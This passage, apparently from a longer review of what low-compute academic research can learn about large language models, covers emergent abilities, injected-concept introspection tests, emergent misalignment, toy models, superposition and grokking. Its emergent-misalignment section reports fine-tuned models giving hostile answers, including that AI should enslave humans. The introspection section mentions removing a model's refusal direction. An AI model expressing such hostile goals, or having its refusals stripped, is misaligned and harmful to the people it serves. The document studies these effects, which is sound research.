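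| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Expected passes on a 200-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 70 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 181 |

As models grow, accuracy per token rises steadily, but the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look more sudden, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score exactly zero out of 200.

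Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the improvement with model size looked smooth. They also produced sudden jumps in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict score. They did not need to train a large model or inspect its internals for this work, since they could buy GPT-3's answers through OpenAI's service.

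The jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is gradual, because someone who needs the correct sum has no use for an answer with eight correct digits out of ten. Later work also suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even with a smooth score. In their experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Loss may therefore be a better guide than parameter count to whether a model has an ability.

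Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. They could sometimes use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times the compute would have it.

The partial scores and the fine-tuning help groups with little compute. A researcher who wants to know whether larger models will have an ability can look for early signs of it in models that fit on her GPUs. But if those models lack the ability, she cannot use them to study how a model that has it works.

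### Models that report on their own activations

In October 2025 Anthropic published a study, summarized in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), that tested whether a model can detect and report a change to its own activations. The result looked like a clear example of a finding only a frontier lab could make.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes a method he calls concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the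 model gave a coherent answer, reported noticing something before it mentioned the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

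The evidence that this ability grows with scale is weaker than the headline result suggests. The two best-performing models are successive versions of the same model, and among the other seven, success was not strongly correlated with capability. Because Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training. Models with only pre-training did no better than chance, so the later stages of training matter a great deal.

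Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on Claude. They can send it questions but can't add anything to its activations, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in a footnote in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They could try it on open-weight models, and Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did so at the University of Texas in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Their work built on code that Neev Parikh had released in November 2025, within about a month of Anthropic's announcement.

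Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of the injections and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the 80 total trials without an injection. These rates exclude incoherent answers, and the grading differs from Lindsey's, so the results can't be used to judge whether Claude is better at this task.

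Of Qwen's wrong answers that named a concept, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. The answers to their control questions also weaken the result. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where the effect held up, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

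This study needs more hardware than a typical group has, but it is still feasible. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11 A100s and Qwen3-235B needs six. At half a byte per parameter, either model would fit on four, though the rounding would change the activations.

Smaller models also show signs of the ability, depending on their training and how researchers test them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B usually denies an injection even though its internal probabilities reflect one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the activation direction that makes Google's Gemma 3 27B refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

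*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B from different stages of training. The pre-trained model reported injections whether or not there were any, and so did the version trained to imitate example answers. The ability to tell the difference appeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. All of these checkpoints have 32 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

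In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, three Harvard students, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), studied models with as few as one billion parameters. They began by showing that it is useless to ask small models a yes-or-no question about whether they detect an injected thought. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about breathing underwater (r = 0.999). *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) had reached the same conclusion about a model of this size.

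Hahami and colleagues therefore showed the models several sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was, so a general tendency to say yes would not help. With five sentences, and at the best layer and injection strength for each model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama did no better than chance (20%), the 3-billion one reached about 65%, and the 8-billion one about 88%. Averaged over all settings, with ten sentences and a 10% chance level, the three models scored 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%.

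Fine-tuning on this task then reversed the order, raising the same average to 60.6% for the smallest model, 34.7% for the middle one and 28.3% for the largest. Studies of other methods for training self-reports also found different effects of scale. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), success at describing learned behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), performance on a different task stayed flat or fell as models grew. A trained skill is weak evidence about what large models do without training, but it shows that a small model can hold the relevant information.

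Singh and colleagues question whether any of this is introspection. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may be reacting to anything unusual rather than specifically to a change inside them. Only Anthropic can run the same test on Opus 4.1, so university researchers still can't check whether it makes the same mistake.

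### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a security class.

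The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and, among open-weight models, in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. At first, it seemed to occur only in fairly large models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which gave them no access to the model's activations, so they could show the effect in that model but not trace its cause.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got broad misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In their best cases, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent for the earlier insecure-code model. Fully fine-tuning a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB of GPU memory before activations, which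 is feasible on a laptop, while a 32-billion-parameter model takes 256 GB, most of the memory of a four-GPU machine.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and found that the effect tended to increase with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, was affected most, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the effect appears only above a minimum model size.

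That reading is too strong. The correlation depends on the models above 200 billion parameters, which include GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Turner and colleagues also found the effect in models well below the supposed minimum size when they used other training data. Small models may recognise that bad medical advice is harmful but not that insecure code is, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

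However, the choice of training data alone does not remove the link with model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, while an 8-billion-parameter version did so 0–9% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rate of 40.7% for Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial data, about the same as the rate for Qwen3-32B.

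*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found no clear relationship between size and overall susceptibility. It also describes two measurement problems. Fine-tuning can make a model less capable, which can lower its score without making it more hostile. The benchmark also leaves out incoherent answers, so a model that often becomes incoherent is judged on a smaller and possibly skewed sample. One model's rate barely changed, from 0.135 to 0.137, perhaps because its architecture differs partly from the usual transformer.

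A university group can use very cheap hardware to study how emergent misalignment arises. But the evidence that it's worse in the largest models comes from a handful of models that a group with four GPUs couldn't fine-tune itself.

### Attention design as well as size

Researchers usually compare models of different sizes from different developers, and those models differ in many ways besides size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that one design choice affects interpretability more than parameter count does.

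An attention head compares queries with keys to find relevant earlier tokens, then uses values to carry information from them. Pythia uses the older design, in which every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. Venkatesh switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to reduce a model's performance by 80%.

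| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three sizes know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

*Number of heads removed, from Venkatesh. Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-pattern task in the first place.*

Differences between the model families are larger than most differences between sizes. If this holds up, some large models could be easier to analyse than smaller ones, and a group that chooses a small model because it expects a simpler mechanism may not find one.

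Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh says he can't fully separate the effects of these from those of attention design. The counts may not be directly comparable either. Heads that share keys and values fail together, so one removal in Qwen can disable six or seven heads. That could account for the whole difference on the repeated-pattern task at around 1.5 billion parameters, but not for the difference of 50 against 1 on facts. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model, which needs one removal for facts according to its table and eight according to its text.

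One result does look like a mechanism changing form with size. Switching off all the attention heads in Qwen's first layer cut factual accuracy by 36.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97.2% at 1.5 billion and 92.8% at 7 billion. The first layer is also the critical one for choosing names in the two larger models, so switching off its heads may break something more general than memory for facts. The jump occurs between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and models of both sizes run on a desktop GPU.

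If neither size nor architecture alone determines which mechanisms two models share, researchers need another basis for extending a result from one to the other. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes asking in what respect the mechanism should match. Components in two models might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of parameter space. A mechanism can generalise in one of these respects but not in another.

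Trott tested when and where attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token appear during training. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed, and ran all 576 snapshots on a laptop. In every size and seed, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position was much less predictable. Even in models of the same size, the strongest head was sometimes in one layer and sometimes in the next.

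However, larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads focused more strongly on the previous token. A researcher who found such heads in a 14-million-parameter Pythia could therefore reasonably predict when they would appear in a 410-million-parameter one, but not where. The test can't support much more than that, because all the models share an architecture and training data, the mechanism is very simple, and Trott measured which tokens the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the output.

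### How long large models stay out of reach

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. If the gap stays about the same and developers keep releasing open-weight models, researchers will be able to inspect much of what only closed models can do today within a year.

In the two cases above, outside researchers already had models in which they could have found the effects, but nobody had yet thought to look. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published its work on self-reports. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model came out in September 2024, five months before the first paper on emergent misalignment. A change of method can also make an effect appear in small models, as when Google researchers reproduced the training instabilities of large models in small ones.

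The four-month figure is an average for general capability, and a particular behaviour may take longer to appear in open-weight models or never appear. Self-reports, for example, depended on preference training. An open-weight developer may train its models differently, so its model could match a closed model's test scores without matching its behaviour.

Some models with downloadable weights are also too expensive for a university to run for long. Holding Kimi K3 takes about 70 H100s, which would cost about $190 an hour to rent. A research group could afford a day or two of experiments if it found a provider willing to rent them that briefly, but it could not afford to keep them for months.

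Experiments that vary the training of a large model will stay out of reach for longer, because releasing a finished model doesn't reduce the compute they need. To settle whether attention design explains Venkatesh's results, someone would have to train two models that differ only in their attention design. Based on the timings for Pythia, training such a pair on four A100s would take about six days at 160 million parameters per model and about 11 months at 6.9 billion.

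## Toy models: chosen for lack of compute or on merit

A university group that cannot afford to train a pair of 7-billion-parameter models can still train thousands of toy models. A shortage of GPUs therefore looks like an obvious explanation for toy-model research. But researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish such research too, which suggests an argument:

1. If researchers used toy models only because they lacked compute, researchers with ample compute would not use them.
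2. Researchers at frontier labs have ample compute, and some of them use toy models.
3. So lack of compute is not the only reason researchers use toy models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a lack of compute could still be the main reason for most toy-model research, or the only reason at universities. Whether the argument supports a stronger conclusion depends on why company researchers chose small models.

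### Toy models made by company researchers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with zero, one and two layers at Anthropic. They left out the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and kept only the attention heads. They could then write the whole one-layer model as a sum:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

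W_E turns a token into a vector, and W_U turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". A zero-layer model consists of this term alone. Each attention head h adds another term, in which A^h determines which tokens the head attends to and the matrices in brackets determine how those tokens affect the scores. For example, a head can make "mind" more likely after "in" if "keep" came earlier. The two-layer models also developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

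The sum gets longer very quickly as models grow. With 12 heads per layer, it has 13 terms for one layer, 169 for two, and about 23 trillion for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, even without the MLP layers. More GPUs would not make it much easier for a person to understand.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They gave it half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations and tested it on the rest. The model fitted the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to get the unseen ones right. They called this late improvement grokking.

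Large training runs sometimes fail in ways that smaller runs with the same settings do not. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate (the size of each training step) is high enough (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023). In one such failure, the scores inside attention heads grow until each head attends to a single token. Researchers had seen this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters, and the remedy used there also worked in small models. Wortsman and colleagues then used small models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a particular learning rate, and confirmed this by training it.

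*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a paper from Meta, introduces five synthetic tasks for comparing model architectures. In one, the model reads a list of links between items and must follow up to 16 of them without writing down intermediate steps. In another, it memorises invented biographies. Allen-Zhu used the tasks to develop Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it. Canon layers at least doubled the number of links that transformers could follow.

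In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes it easier to trace how the model does a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The parts responsible for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

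In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues used very small models, some with a single hidden dimension. Most of the group worked at Anthropic, and one was at Harvard.

| Work | Company | Size of the toy models | Reason given for small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Anthropic | Zero to two layers | Large models are too complex to start with |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | One hidden dimension upwards | Researchers know the right answer in advance |
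| Power and colleagues | OpenAI | 400,000 parameters | Clearer effects, and quick to repeat on one GPU |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Google | 2.4 million parameters upwards | Reproducing the failures at full scale takes too many resources |
| Allen-Zhu, 2025 | Meta | Under 100 million parameters | Less noise, lower cost, more control |
| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI | Up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Sparse models are very inefficient to train |

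Four of the six papers mention cost in some form, although all of these researchers worked for companies with far more compute than any university. The two Anthropic papers give a different reason, that a person can understand a small model completely.

### How the superposition model works

Superposition is one explanation of why single neurons are active for many unrelated concepts. The idea is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers could not check this directly in a language model because they had no list of its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether superposition arises in a network whose features the researchers chose.

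The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. In a model of photographs, a feature might be a dog's floppy ear. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has one column per feature, which is the direction in which h stores that feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the loss

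L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The loss is therefore the squared error in rebuilding each feature, weighted by how much that feature matters.

How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on sparsity. When every feature is always active, it stores the two most important features in one dimension each and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

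The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why. The network can set W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and replaces the second with its average value, or it can set W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂.

If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.6, then under the second option h is 0.6 and the network's raw guesses are 0.6 and −0.6. ReLU turns −0.6 into zero, so both answers are right. If both features are active, at 0.6 and 0.4, h is 0.2 and the network guesses 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing the dimension causes errors only when the two features occur together.

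| Sparsity | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 99% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

*Calculated from the definitions above, with the weights fixed at the values given and b = 0 when the features share the dimension.*

If p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active, dropping one feature gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, and sharing gives p²/3. Sharing is better once p is below 4/7, or about 57%, and its advantage grows quickly as p falls further, because two rare features almost never occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same comparison with features of varying importance and finds a sharp switch between the two solutions. Trained networks switch in much the same way. Without ReLU, the guess of −0.6 would count as an error, and the network would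 never gain by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. The direct method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, every neuron was used for several inputs.

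The researchers could study these models because, as they put it, "we do know what the features are!" They can check every claim about how the network stores a feature against the feature itself. They expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less sure that its geometry, such as features arranged in a pentagon, will carry over.

Researchers still use this model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses versions with 1,000 features to study how loss changes with model size. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies when a network stores all features and when it stores only some, using a version in which every feature is equally important.

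### Limited compute inside companies

Company researchers compete with one another for chips, so they may not have ample compute and may also settle for toy models. But this cannot explain why they use the smallest ones. One training run of Pythia-160M costs about $530 at the October 2026 rental price of an H100, and a researcher at a frontier lab can probably get that much compute. Power and colleagues nonetheless used 400,000 parameters instead of 160 million.

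Limits on compute matter more when an experiment needs many runs. For one set of results, *Toy Models of Superposition* trained 1,000 models at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. Training Pythia-160M a thousand times would cost more than $500,000, which would be hard to justify even at a large company.

Cost can limit company researchers too, as Allen-Zhu's later work shows. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), the follow-up to the 2025 paper, reports that training one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 40,000 H200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. The study therefore compared two or three learning rates per model instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. Runs on the synthetic tasks cost 100 to 1,000 times less.

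Researchers can always use more compute for more runs or larger models, so no budget makes compute irrelevant. The examples from companies show that limited compute affects the choice of toy models even among researchers who have thousands of times more of it than a university. The compute gap alone therefore cannot explain why academics use toy models.

### Checking a toy result in a large model

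Toy models are more worthwhile for company researchers than for academics because a company can follow a toy result with a test on a frontier model. Anthropic did this with superposition, after *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed searching a trained network's activations for the directions that represent features and warned that doing so for a large language model would be a major engineering challenge.

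In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted more than 4,000 features and found most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to both text and images.

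Anthropic tried the method on the one-layer model, which took little compute, before applying it to Claude, a model thousands of times more complex. No university could have applied it to Claude, because Claude is a closed model.

Similarly, Allen-Zhu's 2025 paper used models with under 100 million parameters to predict that Canon layers would improve transformers. The 2026 paper tested this and other predictions with 64 training runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In all four settings that compared standard transformers with and without the layers, the worst model with them had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best model without them. At 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

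This is good evidence that a synthetic task can predict what happens at a larger scale, although the same researcher made the predictions and tested them. The larger-scale test was also expensive. Sixteen of the 64 runs used models with 8 billion parameters, and at the reported cost those 16 come to about 640,000 GPU-hours and $1.6 million. Four H200s would take about 18 years to complete them.

If Anthropic's researchers began with a one-layer model when they could have gone straight to a larger one, they had a reason other than lack of compute. This holds even if they could check the results on larger models later. But the possibility of a later check makes their choice weaker evidence about why academics use toy models. An academic may be unable to go beyond the toy model, so a choice that is sensible for a company can be a compromise at a university.

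The compromise is greatest for claims about training, such as whether an architecture learns faster, because researchers cannot test such claims on a finished open-weight model. Meta helped somewhat by publishing the code and results for all 64 runs and the parameters of the 16 transformer models.

### What companies choose to publish

Toy models may also make up a larger share of the research companies publish than of the research they do. A paper on a two-layer network reveals nothing about how a company trains its products, so it should pass internal review more easily than one about the latest commercial model.

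Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Wortsman and colleagues published fixes for failures in large training runs, and competitors could use those fixes directly. Anthropic followed its study of a one-layer model with a study of a commercial model. Meta released the weights of its main language models for years, so its researchers had less reason to choose small models for secrecy.

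More importantly, selective publication does not affect the argument, which requires only that some company researchers chose toy models when they could have used larger ones. The published papers are enough to show that. Counting company papers could still overstate the share of company research done on toy models, because the count would miss unpublished work on larger models.

### What university researchers got from grokking

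Company and university researchers may both use toy models, but to study different questions. Research on grokking partly fits this description. OpenAI researchers discovered the effect and reported its main properties, and outside researchers then worked out much of the explanation.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues, a group of independent researchers and academics from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The transformer learned a quite different strategy, which Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood only in retrospect.

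The model treats each number as a position on a clock with 113 hours. It converts the number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does the same for b, then combines the two using rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is the correct remainder and is smaller for any other c. With only one value of k, the best wrong answers score about 0.998, too close to 1 to be reliable, so the trained model adds the scores for several values of k. A wrong answer that nearly matches on one value usually scores low on the others.

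Knowing the algorithm let the group measure how much of it the model had learned at each point in training. Test accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, but these measurements showed that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually before the rise. The rise came as the model removed the answers it had memorised.

Researchers can check their explanation of a toy model trained on addition modulo 113 against every possible question, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769. More compute would not make this possible for a large language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. There is also no complete written rule for how to continue a sentence, as there is for modular addition.

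Toy results can also mislead if they are specific to the toy model. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) at MIT traced grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss change with the overall size of a network's parameters. Using this idea, they produced grokking in models trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from models trained on arithmetic tables. Grokking is therefore not confined to arithmetic or inevitable when models learn it. They showed this by changing the training conditions, without needing a large model.

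A university researcher with unlimited GPUs would still have good reason to use a toy model to explain grokking. The division of roles between universities and companies is not strict, though, since Anthropic's superposition study is also an attempt to explain a small network completely, and MIT's study extended a finding beyond toy data.

### How much of the toy-model research compute explains

Nobody appears to have sorted toy-model papers by why researchers kept the models small, so any estimate of how much compute influenced that choice has to be based on the type of research question.

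Lack of compute explains the choice of a toy model least when researchers want a complete explanation that they can check against a known answer, as in work on superposition, modular addition and transformers with at most two layers. Larger models would defeat the purpose of these experiments.

Compute matters more to the choice of a toy model when researchers need to control the training data exactly, but it is not the main reason. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses tasks from Allen-Zhu's collection to test whether the mix of easy and hard examples shapes the loss curve during training. The experiment varies that mix while keeping the model, training method and type of task the same. Ordinary text doesn't allow this control because nobody knows how difficult each part of it is for a model. Using a small model also means that repeating the experiment with different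 mixes takes less compute.

Architecture research is the clearest case of toy models being used in place of larger experiments. The 2025 paper describes a typical academic training run as 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Judging by the timings for Pythia-1B, this would take about eight days on four A100s. At this size, changing the random starting values or the order of the data can move test accuracy by 2% to 4%, while the improvements researchers look for are often around 2%. A university group can therefore complete such a run without learning much from it, which gives it a strong reason to use synthetic tasks instead.

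But even here, more compute would not make the synthetic tasks unnecessary. In the 2026 paper, the models trained on a trillion tokens did little better than guessing on a simple question that required combining two facts from the text. The best, the 8-billion-parameter transformers, got about 50% when random guessing would give 33%, and they mostly lost that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Scores this close to chance cannot show which architecture reasons better, but small models trained on the synthetic tasks had already shown differences in this skill.

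Some academics may also prefer toy models partly because they have had to work without large ones. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked seven researchers about the future of academic work in the field. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued for controlled experiments on merit, calling them a promising way to understand neural networks because theoretical analysis often needs unrealistic assumptions. Max Welling suggested leaving the engineering work of scaling to industry and advised academics to pick their problems wisely. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University said that many academics might need to refocus or move into industry. Academics who follow such advice may come to prefer questions that suit toy models.

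Company papers show that toy models would remain useful if the compute gap closed, but not how often university researchers choose them for lack of compute. The research most likely to change is work that uses synthetic tasks because real pre-training is too expensive. Researchers doing that work would probably keep the tasks and add larger training runs to test the results.

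## The argument from comparative advantage

Company researchers can run large experiments that universities can't afford, so academics could concentrate on small models instead. The economic idea of comparative advantage appears to support this, because two parties can both gain by specialising even when one is better at everything. But it applies to research only under several conditions, some of which often aren't met.

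### A two-person example

A person has an absolute advantage at a task if they can do more of it than someone else in the same time. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less of their other work to do the same amount. Suppose a lab researcher and an academic can each spend a month on experiments with frontier models, studies of small models, or a mix of the two.

| | Frontier experiments in a month | Small-model studies in a month | What one small-model study costs |
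|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher | 6 | 3 | 2 frontier experiments |
| Academic | 0.5 | 2 | A quarter of a frontier experiment |

*Invented figures.*

The lab researcher has the absolute advantage at both tasks. But he gives up two frontier experiments for each small study he does, while the academic gives up only a quarter of one, so she has the comparative advantage in small studies.

If the academic and the lab researcher each split the month evenly between the two kinds of work, together they produce 3.25 frontier experiments and 2.5 small studies. If the academic does only small studies and the lab researcher spends a quarter of his month on them, they produce 4.5 frontier experiments and 2.75 small studies. Both totals rise, although nobody works longer or gets more compute.

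In a month, the academic can do two small studies or half a frontier experiment, so she should specialise in small studies if each is worth more than a quarter of a frontier experiment. The lab researcher should put frontier work first as long as a small study is worth less than two frontier experiments.

The argument is in one way stronger for research than for trade in goods, because both researchers can use every published result, whereas two countries have to divide the wheat and cloth they produce. But the example makes the argument look stronger than it is by treating every study as equally useful. The hundredth study of GPT-2 Small probably teaches less than the first, so advice that is good for one academic may be bad if all of them follow it.

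### Whether results from small models carry over

Some studies of small models are worth doing even if they reveal nothing about larger ones. But if the aim is to understand frontier models, specialising in small models makes sense only if the results carry over or someone can check whether they do.

The evidence is most encouraging for research on model design. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. Earlier studies had found scaling laws unreliable at such small sizes. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor choices of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64,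 and an accurate one only with 256.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a small model can therefore mistake the effect of poor tuning for an effect of model size.

Each of the smallest models trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a search of 256 combinations would take four GPUs less than three days. The same search at 34 million parameters would take 64 times as much compute. If academics have to work to this standard, they may not manage the two small studies a month assumed in the example.

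Lourie and colleagues then revisited whether a transformer should normalise (rescale) its activations before or after each main step of its computation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained 1,535 small models, which by their figures took about as much compute as training four or five models with a billion parameters. Normalising before each step worked better, which matches current practice.

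Recovering a known answer is an easier test than finding a new one. The predictions for much larger models also depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same lowest possible loss. Normalising afterwards eventually did better if each design had its own, but continued to do worse if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against simply choosing the design with the lowest extrapolated loss. Their method also requires the training data to stay the same, so it can't compare datasets. And because it predicts loss, it doesn't show whether two models work the same way inside, which interpretability researchers usually need to know.

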